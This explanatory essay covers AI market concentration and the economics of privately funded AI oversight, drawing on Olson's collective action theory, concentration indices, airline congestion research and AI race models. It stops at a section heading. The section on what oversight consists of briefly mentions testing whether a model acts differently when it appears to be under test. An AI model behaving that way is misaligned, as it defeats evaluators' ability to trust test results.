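# Market concentration and privately funded AI oversight

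## What private oversight of AI is and how concentrated the industry is

Oversight of artificial intelligence means testing, monitoring and auditing AI systems and the companies that build them, to find and report dangers. Governments do some of this work with tax money. Companies, their owners or private donors pay for the rest, which is called privately supplied oversight. Market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market, partly determines how much oversight these funders pay for and how far anyone can trust the findings.

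Suppose a good evaluator, an outside organization that tests models it did not build, needs $60 million a year. Three large AI companies could fund it with $20 million each, but the evaluator would be testing those same companies, and any one of them could take away a third of its budget by leaving. If three hundred small companies split the budget equally, each would pay $200,000, too little for any of them to influence the findings by threatening to stop. But each could also decide that such a small share won't be missed, and if enough of them did, the evaluator would never open.

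### What oversight consists of

Before a release, testers try to learn what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, they may check whether it can help someone break into a network, or whether it acts differently when it appears to be under test. Once the model is in use, staff and software monitor its activity for misuse and malfunction. Auditors check whether the company follows its own safety rules and protects its systems from theft. When something goes wrong, investigators reconstruct what happened and why.

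Different parts of this work benefit different people. Monitoring mostly benefits the company that does it, because it keeps fraudsters out and helps retain paying customers. A test result on one model is useful chiefly to that model's developer and its customers, whereas a new testing method is useful to every developer. An audit gives the audited company something to show buyers and insurers, but it benefits the public only if the auditor publishes it. Incident investigation has the widest benefit because any company with a similar system can avoid the same failure, though the company under investigation bears most of the embarrassment.

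In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure. Developers use it to assess themselves, customers to choose products, investors to allocate money and regulators to decide when to intervene. They point to clinical trials and aviation, where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting keep information reliable in a way private incentives do not.

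### Who benefits and who pays

Suppose a stairwell fire alarm for a block of twelve flats costs $600 and is worth $100 to each household. It is worth $1,200 in total, but no household will buy it alone. The alarm is a public good because it protects people who did not pay for it, and protecting one more person does not reduce the protection for others. A household that waits for its neighbours to buy the alarm and then benefits from it is free-riding. If one landlord owns eight of the flats and can charge higher rent for a safer building, the landlord collects $800 of the benefit and buys the alarm. The landlord has internalized that benefit. To internalize a benefit or cost is to receive or bear it oneself, and so to count it when deciding. If a fire could also spread to the shop next door, the shopkeeper faces a third-party harm, which is harm to someone who neither makes nor buys the product.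 Even a landlord who owned all twelve flats would ignore the shopkeeper's loss unless a court made the landlord pay for it.

A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models resembles the alarm, except that some tests become less useful when many people use them. Once developers know the contents of a benchmark (a standardized test), they can tune a model to it, and the score then measures the tuning. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. When the evaluator kept its test items and their weighting secret, scores came closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks and moved further from it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses to check against real markets. The results suggest that an evaluator may have to keep part of its work secret and give up some of the wider benefit of publishing it.

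### How to measure concentration

Economists commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, with each share in percent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000. Three equal firms have 33.3% each, so the index is 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333. Forty equal firms have 2.5% each, which gives 40 × 2.5² = 250. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with half the market adds 2,500 to the index, while five firms with a tenth each add 500 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

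The AI industry can appear more or less concentrated depending on whether companies' shares are measured by revenue, use or computing power, and on how broadly the market is defined.

### Concentration in each layer of the industry

**Chips.** Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The research group Epoch AI put the share at over 60% in data from January 2026, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Google's share is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own processors, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

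**Cloud computing.** Cloud companies own data centres and rent out the machines inside them. Worldwide cloud spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), using data from Synergy Research Group, gives Amazon 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle have 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each, while a dozen others have around 1% each. The squares of these shares add up to roughly 1,360, about the same as in a market of seven or eight equal-sized firms. A year earlier the three leaders had 29%, 20% and 13%, so their shares have moved closer together.

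Those figures cover all rented computing, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and became more so through 2025. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power chipmakers have sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's holdings are chips it designed itself.

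Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five of the largest were using at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. The middle estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceX's. The order at the top is uncertain because the ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Much of the hardware serves smaller developers and other uses.

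Figures for sales to businesses are older and differ on who leads. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated that by mid-2025 Anthropic's models handled 32% of businesses' use of large language models, OpenAI's 25%, Google's 20% and Meta's 9%. Menlo is a substantial investor in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) notes, so it has a stake in the result. Its later figures for 2025, reported in Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market*, give Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture firm a16z, found OpenAI far ahead, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models.

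Part of the disagreement comes from method. Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers, some of them at startups, and measured use. The a16z survey measured spending and covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, whose default supplier was OpenAI, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The dispute matters little for measuring concentration, because both sets of numbers give a high index.

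| Market | Measure | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI computing power, January 2026 | at least 3,600 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | about 1,360 | Haranas |
| Five frontier developers | Computing power used, end of 2025, counting only these five | about 2,220 | Epoch AI |
| Models for businesses | Use, mid-2025 | about 2,130 | Menlo Ventures |
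| Models for businesses | Use, 2025, later figures | about 2,830 | Aigazine |
| Models for large companies | Spending, late 2025 | at least 3,100 | a16z |

**Applications** are finished products built on models, such as coding assistants and customer-service tools. According to Aigazine, businesses spent $19 billion on them in 2025, about half of their $37 billion total for generative AI. These totals don't show how the money is divided among sellers, so they can't be used to calculate a concentration index. It is clearer that many application makers depend on the same few model suppliers. In programming, where business use is heavy, Anthropic's models had 54% of the market, OpenAI's about 21% and Google's about 11%, according to 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*. Model developers also sell their own applications, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude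 Code, so they compete with some of their customers.

### Why the layers differ

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale. A developer that spends $1 billion on training needs $1,000 from each of a million customers to recover that cost alone, but only $10 from each of a hundred million. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra put this cost structure at the centre of their 2024 working paper on the market for AI models, which Korinek summarizes in INET's *Neural Network Effects*. At the time, training cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while running the finished model was comparatively cheap. One model could also serve copy editors, programmers and doctors, so a developer could spread the training cost across industries as well as customers.

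Korinek and Vipra add three scarce inputs: computing power, data and skilled people. The computing power used for frontier models had roughly quadrupled every year for fifteen years. They also describe ways a lead could reinforce itself. A popular model generates user data that helps improve it, customers find it inconvenient to switch, and a company with a strong model can use it to help build the next one. At the time, though, competition was fierce. Fourteen companies had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, and prices were so low that some observers thought the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models.

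Later sales figures support part of this account. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, so an early lead did not shut out competitors. Yet the top three developers still held 77% between them. Newcomers could overtake the leader if they could pay the cost of entry, which has kept rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

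Research on how firms profit from inventions offers a different explanation. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that secrecy and patents will not keep rivals out of AI for long, because the knowledge spreads. Protection comes from complementary assets, the things a company needs to turn an invention into a business, such as data centres and private stores of data. Companies that control these assets can limit rivals' access to them. The likely result is that a few companies make models and many newcomers are confined to applications, much as in the smartphone industry. The paper includes expertise in AI safety and governance among the assets that grow with early success. If it is right, the companies best able to carry out oversight will tend to be those that already lead the market.

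Some companies operate at several layers of the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google also sells models that compete with theirs. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that one company can be an infrastructure supplier, model developer, investor and competitor to its own customers at once. Counting model makers therefore overstates how many independent centres of power the industry has.

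### Few big sellers, many usable models

In late 2025 Microsoft's cloud platform offered more than 11,000 models, according to Advanced Television's *Research*. Many were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best of these are only months behind the leading closed models. Business use is much more concentrated than this range of choice suggests. Open models accounted for only about 12% of it in 42neurons' figures, and Meta's alone made up two thirds of that share. Free models also bring their developers little or no direct revenue, so even a widely downloaded one may barely show up in spending figures.

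Revenue indicates which companies can pay for checks and have a business to lose if AI causes a disaster, while the number of capable models in circulation indicates how many systems would need checking. If an industry has three rich developers and several hundred altered copies of free models, paying to test the three developers' models leaves the copies untested. Open models lower the barriers to entry, as Marciniak grants, but training or running them at scale still requires advanced chips and large cloud platforms.

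### The market for evaluation

Testing and auditing AI is a separate and far smaller market, in which the frontier developers are buyers or subjects instead of sellers. A year of the hypothetical $60 million evaluator would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on thirteen hours of computing in the third quarter of 2026. A frontier developer that wants an evaluator to exist could easily afford to fund one.

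The markets for AI development and AI evaluation can be concentrated to different degrees. Five developers might share one evaluator or choose among twenty, and forty developers might all rely on the same one. Academic groups, independent laboratories and commercial auditors all evaluate models today. Dave and colleagues note that these evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the developers they evaluate or sell them other services. Customers can do little to correct for this because they cannot assess a model's capabilities directly and so rely on scores.

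Concentration in computing power also limits who can evaluate AI systems without a developer's help. Universities are the obvious outside evaluators, but research that Marciniak reviews found that purely academic teams do a declining share of the work in computing-intensive fields, and warned that independent scrutiny of influential systems may shrink as a result. A university that relies on donated cloud credits or a company's models can be drawn towards questions that suit the donor and away from replication and safety testing.

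## How a company's share of the benefit decides whether it pays

A frontier developer can easily afford an evaluator, but whether it has a financial reason to pay for one depends on how much of the benefit it receives. The American economist Mancur Olson set out this general rule in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explains why some groups act in their common interest and others don't. He applied it to labour unions, shareholders and property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. It applies equally to AI companies that would all gain if one of them paid for oversight.

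### Olson's condition

Suppose a public good costs C and is worth V to a whole group. A member who receives a fraction F of that value gains F × V once the good exists, whoever paid for it. Buying it alone leaves the member better off when

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C/V.

A member pays alone when its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. The landlord with eight flats would therefore pay for the whole fire alarm, but a household with one flat would not.

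Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member meets the condition. He expected such a group to get its public good even if the members never met or signed anything. In a "latent" group, every member is so small that the others don't notice whether it pays. Olson expected these members to contribute nothing unless someone compelled them or rewarded contributors separately. The three hundred small companies that might split the cost of a $60 million evaluator form a latent group.

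The outcome is harder to predict when three large companies split the same bill. Perhaps none of them gains enough to pay $60 million alone, but each would notice if another withdrew, because the remaining two would each have to pay $10 million more. Fear of losing the evaluator may keep all three paying. Olson called this an "intermediate" group and thought one could not tell from theory whether it would succeed.

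The condition depends on the largest company's share, which the Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not reveal. If C/V is 0.3 for a public good, four companies with 25% of the market each have an index of 2,500, and none of them will pay for the good alone. A market with one company at 50% and fifty at 1% each has almost the same index, 2,550, but the large company will pay.

Olson assumed that members of a group act from self-interest. A founder who funds safety tests out of conviction may do so at any market share. Olson's condition helps predict what companies will do without such convictions, or when their shareholders object to the expense.

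### Three kinds of loss that oversight can prevent

Market share measures F well for only some of the benefits of AI oversight. Oversight can prevent accidents that a company would pay for itself, losses that the whole industry would share, and harm to third parties.

When a coding assistant deletes a customer's database, its maker may have to pay damages and may lose the contract. Any company will spend something to avoid that, whatever its share of the market. But a larger company has more reason to spend when the cost of prevention is fixed. A monitoring system that costs $10 million a year and prevents losses equal to 1% of sales pays for itself once annual sales pass $1 billion, so a company with $100 million in sales would not buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists fixed upfront costs among the reasons frontier developers spend too little on safety research.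 Another reason is that much of the benefit goes to companies that did not pay.

An accident at one company can also cost its competitors money. Customers may become wary of AI in general, and lawmakers may pass stricter rules for every developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Trout draws a comparison with Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant whose partial meltdown in 1979 damaged confidence in the nuclear industry as well as in the plant's owner. If an AI accident reduced demand across the industry in the same way, a company with 30% of sales would bear roughly 30% of the loss. It therefore has a selfish reason to help prevent accidents at other companies, for example by paying for testing methods that competitors can also use.

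Market share is only a rough guide to a company's part of these shared losses. Some customers who leave the company that had the accident will go to a competitor, which may gain more from them than it loses from the general fall in demand. Stricter rules can hurt a small company more if compliance costs every company about the same. Current sales understate what a fast-growing company could lose, because the accident would also reduce its future profits.

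Harm to third parties is different because the developer may not bear any of it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer loses nothing from the patients' injuries unless a court orders it to pay compensation or public anger leads to lost sales and stricter laws. The same is true of a monopolist, since controlling the whole market doesn't make it bear the patients' losses.

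Liability can make a developer take harm to third parties into account, but only up to the value of its assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay what it might owe. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the owners can lose no more than their $10 billion, so they count an expected loss of $10 million, or 1% of the expected damage. Owners of a company worth $500 billion would count half of it. Large companies may therefore take third-party harm more seriously than small ones do, but only where the law holds them liable for it.

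Trout argues that insurance could do the most good for catastrophic accidents, which market pressure does little to prevent. He has a professional interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although he states that the company did not fund the research. He also doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear unless governments require it. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, so a company's own reasons for paying matter a good deal.

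### Who pays for a fixed programme

Suppose a programme of published safety tests costs $100 million and saves AI companies $400 million in shared losses and outsiders $4 billion. These figures exclude accidents that a single company would pay for itself, since each company would guard against those anyway.

Each company counts only its market share of the 400. A company with half the market gains 200 and pays 100, so it comes out 100 ahead. One with 4% gains 16, so it would lose 84 by paying alone. Paying alone is profitable only above a market share of 100/400, or 25%. A monopolist would pay because it gains the full 400, but it still counts only about 9% of the 4,400 that the programme saves. If the programme cost 500, even the monopolist would refuse to pay, although society would be 3,900 better off with it.

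Menlo Ventures' estimates of market share for mid-2025 suggest that companies in a real industry could be close to the break-even point. Anthropic, with 32% of business use, would gain 128 and pay. OpenAI, with 25%, would gain exactly the 100 it would cost to pay, so it would have no reason to prefer either choice. Google would gain 80 and Meta 36, both less than the cost. The a16z survey gave OpenAI a larger share, about 56% of large companies' spending, and at that share it would gain 224 and clearly pay. The costs and savings here are invented, so these results are not predictions of what the companies will do.

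When one company pays for oversight, the others benefit without paying. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great. The largest company cannot easily end this by threatening to stop paying, because it would lose more than any other company if the oversight programme closed.

Another difficulty for two companies with half the market each is that either can wait for the other to pay, which a monopolist cannot do. Both would gain 200, so either would pay if it were sure that the other would not. But if only one pays, it ends up 100 ahead and the other ends up 200 ahead. If each thinks the other is equally likely to pay or wait, waiting gains it 100 on average, the same as paying. If both then choose at random with equal odds, neither pays in a quarter of cases. Olson recognized that a privileged group could fail in this way but doubted that its members would make the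 mistake permanently.

Sharing the cost would help small companies too. If 25 companies with 4% each paid 4 and gained 16, each would be 12 better off. But each would be 16 better off if the other 24 covered its share, so a voluntary collection may fail even when every company wants the programme.

Liability changes the result in this example more than concentration does. Suppose courts made AI companies compensate outsiders in full, with each company paying in proportion to its market share. A company with 4% of the market would then receive 4% of the 4,400 benefit, or 176, and would fund the whole programme alone. If victims recovered only a tenth of their losses, the companies' combined benefit would be 800, and the market share a company needs before it would fund the programme alone would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Both results depend on the companies having enough assets to pay the claims.

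### How much oversight a company buys

A company can usually choose how much oversight to fund by deciding how long to test and how many auditors to hire. Suppose spending q on oversight saves the industry 40√q. The first example fits this formula, since spending 100 saves 40 × 10 = 400. Quadrupling the spending only doubles the savings, because testers usually find the most obvious dangers first.

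A company with market share s receives 40s√q of the savings and pays q, so its net gain is

40s√q − q.

One more unit of spending raises the industry's savings by 20/√q, the derivative of 40√q, and the company receives s times that amount. It keeps spending as long as the next unit brings back more than the 1 it costs. It stops when

20s/√q = 1, so √q = 20s and q = 400s².

A monopolist, with s = 1, spends 400. A company with half the market spends 400 × 0.25 = 100. The next unit of spending would save the industry about 2, but the company would receive only 1 of that, so it has no reason to spend more. A company with 4% of the market spends 400 × 0.0016 = 0.64.

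If outsiders save ten times as much as the industry, they save 400√q and total savings are 440√q. The next unit then saves society 220/√q. Setting this equal to 1 gives √q = 220 and a social optimum of q = 48,400.

| Who chooses the amount | Spending | Industry saves | Outsiders save | Total savings minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 4% | 0.64 | 32 | 320 | 351 |
| Company with 50% | 100 | 400 | 4,000 | 4,300 |
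| Monopolist | 400 | 800 | 8,000 | 8,400 |
| Society as a whole | 48,400 | 8,800 | 88,000 | 48,400 |

The monopolist spends 625 times as much as the company with 4%, but less than 1% of what would be best for society. It counts one eleventh of the savings, and spending rises with the square of the share a company counts, so it spends 1/121 of the optimum. It still secures about 17% of the greatest possible net benefit (last column), because the first money spent achieves the most.

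Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build a similar model of the organizations that write AI benchmarks. A good benchmark has a social value V, of which its producer captures a fraction α between 0 and 1. The producer weighs αV against its costs rather than the whole of V, so it invests less than is best for society. In the square-root example, α is 1/11 for a monopolist, 1/22 for a company with half the market and 1/275 for one with 4%. Concentration cannot raise α above 1/11, because the other 10/11 of the value goes to outsiders.

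Adding more companies does not add more oversight if they all benefit from the same work. Two companies that each have half the market both want total spending of 100, so once one has spent that much, the other adds nothing. Twenty-five companies with 4% each produce a total of 0.64. Olson likewise concluded that, in groups generally, once the member with the largest share has bought what it wants, nobody else has a reason to buy more.

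The formula favors small companies by making the first unit of spending the most productive. But Olson pointed out that the first unit is often the most expensive, because somebody has to set up an organization before it can do any work. The company with 4% of the market gains 1.28 from spending 0.64, so any set-up cost above 0.64 would stop it from contributing. A company with half the market would still contribute if setting up cost 99.

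The square in 400s² also comes from assuming that savings rise with the square root of spending. If they rose with the fourth root, so that the benefit of extra testing shrank faster, a company with half the market would spend about 40% as much as a monopolist instead of 25%. Larger companies would still spend more, but by a smaller margin.

If companies had to compensate outsiders for even a tenth of their losses, the industry would have 80√q at stake instead of 40√q, and every company would spend four times as much. A company with half the market would then spend 400, as much as a monopolist with no liability.

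### Whether dominant airlines count the delays they cause

Economists can test this mechanism at airports, where they can observe both an airline's share of flights and the minutes of delay. At most US airports, airlines may schedule as many flights as they like, and aircraft queue for the runway. Suppose an airline operates 60 of the 100 flights in a busy period, and one more flight would delay each of them by six seconds. The extra flight would cause ten minutes of delay in total, six for the airline itself and four for its competitors. If Olson's reasoning holds, the airline will consider only its own six minutes when deciding whether to add the flight.

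Brueckner (2002), in *Airport congestion when carriers have market power*, worked out what this implies. An airline with an airport to itself fully internalizes congestion, while each of several competing airlines internalizes only the delays it imposes on its own flights. Brueckner, in *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, a later lecture, derives the result for two airlines with f₁ and f₂ flights. Let p be what passengers would pay for a trip without delays, τ the ordinary cost of a flight, c the cost of congestion per flight, and c′ the rise in that cost when somebody adds a flight. The first airline adds flights until

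p − τ = c + f₁c′,

whereas the best outcome for both airlines together requires

p − τ = c + (f₁ + f₂)c′.

The missing term, f₂c′, is the harm to the other airline. A toll of that amount on each flight would correct the first airline's decision. An airline with 60% of the flights would pay for 40% of the harm an extra flight causes, and one with 10% would pay for 90%. The theory therefore implies lower tolls for larger airlines, which Brueckner considers politically hopeless.

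Brueckner's first evidence came from a small sample of aggregate figures, and he called it rudimentary. In 2003, Mayer and Sinai published a much larger study, *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*, using records of 66 million flights at more than 250 US airports between 1988 and 2000. They compared each flight's actual travel time with the shortest time any flight took on that route in the same month, so that airlines could not hide delays by padding their timetables. The average flight took about 30 minutes longer than that minimum.

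Delays were shorter at more concentrated airports, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. An increase of 2,000 points in an airport's Herfindahl-Hirschman index was associated with delays 0.3 to 1.4 minutes shorter. The smaller figure comes from following the same airports over time, which removes lasting differences between them, such as the number of runways. In similar estimates, a move from the average index of 4,000 to complete monopoly cut delays by 1.1 to 1.6 minutes. The reduction was 1.9 to 2.3 minutes when Mayer and Sinai left out four airports where the government capped departures.

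They found that hub scheduling had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. A hub airline brings many flights in at about the same time, lets passengers change planes, and then sends the flights out together. Its flights from the largest hubs took up to 5.6 minutes longer than other airlines' flights from the same airports. The hub airline bore most of this delay itself and evidently thought the connections were worth it. A company can therefore take full account of a harm to itself and still accept it. Similarly, a dominant AI company that would bear most of the damage from an accident might still release a risky model if it expected the profits to be larger.

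The economist Joseph Daniel has long disputed that dominant airlines internalize congestion at all. According to ACCESS Magazine, he points to the "competitive fringe", the small airlines at an airport that believe their own few flights don't affect congestion. If the dominant airline gives up a peak-time slot, one of them may take it, so the dominant airline loses a flight and its passengers wait just as long. According to Brueckner's summary, Daniel's simulations predict fairly even traffic if the hub airline takes account of its own delays, but the peaks in actual schedules are too sharp to fit that prediction.

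Daniel and Harback (2005), in *Do Airlines that Dominate Traffic at Hub Airports Experience Less Delay?*, reused the models of Brueckner and of Mayer and Sinai. They counted only the queuing delays that arise when traffic temporarily exceeds an airport's capacity, since an airline could avoid these by moving a flight to another time. With this change, they no longer found evidence of internalization at 27 large US airports. In *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, Daniel and Harback (2008) estimated delays for every minute of operation on peak travel days, separating those an airline imposes on its own aircraft from those it imposes on others. Their tests again largely rejected internalization.

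Other researchers have since found some support for it. *Internalization of congestion at US hub airports* (Ater, 2012) found that busy periods lasted longer and delays were shorter where the hub airline operated a greater share of flights, as one would expect if the airline were spreading out its own traffic. Calzada and Fageda (2023) studied daily flights at six Spanish airports in 2017 and 2018 and found that hub-and-spoke airlines with a large presence at the destination airport had fewer delays than other airlines, despite facing little competitive pressure to be punctual.

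*Congesting the commons* (Molnar, 2013) offers a less benign explanation for the sharp peaks. Between 8 and 9 a.m. in June 2007, airlines scheduled an average of 62 departures from Newark airport, near New York, although no more than 48 ever left in that hour. Continental, which used Newark as a hub, had scheduled 79% of the departures. Molnar used weather patterns to identify the times of day when one more flight would cause the most congestion. Airlines avoided those times at ordinary airports but added flights then at their hubs, especially at the times competitors valued most. He concludes that a hub airline accepts delays to its own passengers because a crowded runway discourages competitors from entering.

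Molnar also criticizes Daniel's original model for assuming that all flights in a given period would ideally leave at the same time, whatever their destination. That assumption makes an ordinary cluster of connecting flights look strategic. The criticism weakens the strongest evidence against internalization, but Molnar's own findings don't give much confidence that dominant airlines internalize delays. On balance, the studies suggest that dominance gives an airline some reason to limit its own delays, but that profits from connections or from keeping competitors out can outweigh it.

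Airlines can also judge the benefit of reducing delays more easily than AI companies can judge the benefit of safety tests. A delayed aircraft costs its owner fuel and wages the same day, and the airline can see which flights caused the queue. An AI company deciding whether to fund safety tests must guess the chance of a rare accident, perhaps at another company, and how much the public reaction would reduce its own sales. If even airlines with a large share of the traffic reduce delays only modestly, AI companies with a large share of the market may spend only a little more on shared safety work.

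Even an airline that perfectly internalized its own delays would ignore the delays it caused other airlines. If delays fell evenly on all flights, Continental would have counted 79 of every 100 minutes of delay it caused at Newark. If it had bought out every competitor, it would have counted all 100, but it would still have had no reason to count the sleep lost by people living under the flight path. Molnar notes that some urban airports have noise rules that limit flights at certain hours.

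## Whether fewer rivals means more spending on safety

A large market share gives a company a reason to pay for safety, but competition affects whether it has the time and money. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that skipped the tests. If competition has also pushed prices close to cost, the developer may have little to spend on tests. Yet if customers prefer safer products, competition could make every company spend more on safety. Researchers have modeled both possibilities and disagree mainly about whether safety helps or hurts a company trying to get ahead.

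### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

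A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

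se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

With n teams, every team chooses total safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A single team has no rivals, so it takes every precaution.

The risk is lower when enmity is low. It is also lower when μ is high, because skill then matters more than haste. What the teams know matters too. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. The most capable team always wins, so the risk is high only if even the best team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e (or 1, if that is lower), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the level of enmity. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would then have to give up so much safety that it prefers to lose.

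The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when e = 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Extra teams usually add risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, five teams are safer than two because all five are unlikely to be weak at once. AI developers today can study each other's released models but not unreleased ones, so their situation is somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's.

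Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage mergers. But their result that a lone team is perfectly safe depends on the generous assumptions that safety work only slows the team down and that the team loses everything in a disaster. A real monopolist must pay for its tests and can leave outsiders with most of the damage. The race in their model also has a single prize, whereas a company that expects to sell models for years has a reputation to protect.

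### When safer products sell better

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which safety increases profits. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the provider, suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty.

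The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then bargains with it separately over an access fee. Next, each firm decides how much more safety training, based on data suited to its business, to buy for its own version. Finally, the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one.

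A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it sell more bookings. Some of these bookings are new, but others come from competing agencies. The agency gains from both, although a booking that moves between agencies adds little to the industry's total profit. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than it would if the agencies were maximizing their combined profit.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. With m firms, the ratio between what one firm gains from lower costs and what the industry gains is

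(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. If accident costs halve each time the amount of safety data doubles, a firm's chosen level of safety rises with the square root of its gain. Each firm would then aim for about 53% more safety training than the industry's best level.

This result compares competing firms with the same firms acting together, so it doesn't show whether five firms spend more than two. Competition gives each firm a reason to outspend its rivals on safety, but extra competitors also reduce each firm's sales and profits, and so its gain from avoiding accidents. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety each one aims for by about 17%.

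The provider underinvests for a different reason. Its training makes every firm's chatbot safer, so its work becomes more valuable as it gains customers, but it profits only through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it receives half the gains from each negotiation under a flat subscription, and the value of its general-purpose data to the firms rises with the square root of the amount. As long as the firms also do some training themselves, the provider will produce only a quarter of the amount that is best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to produce more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidize the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved.

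Tsoy limits the analysis to ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. This matters because customers notice when a chatbot misleads them, but can't tell whether a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce everyday faults. Precautions against rare dangers that customers can't see mostly slow developers down, as in the race to build the first powerful AI.

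Newcomers may also be under less pressure to be safe than established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a market in which an established company risks damage to its reputation if its model falls short on safety, while a newcomer can avoid that damage more easily. When safety and performance conflict, the established company has to give up some performance, and extra data helps it less and less. The newcomer can match its performance with much less data. This makes a concentrated market easier to enter, but the newcomer may have put less effort into safety.

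### Banks with more or less to lose

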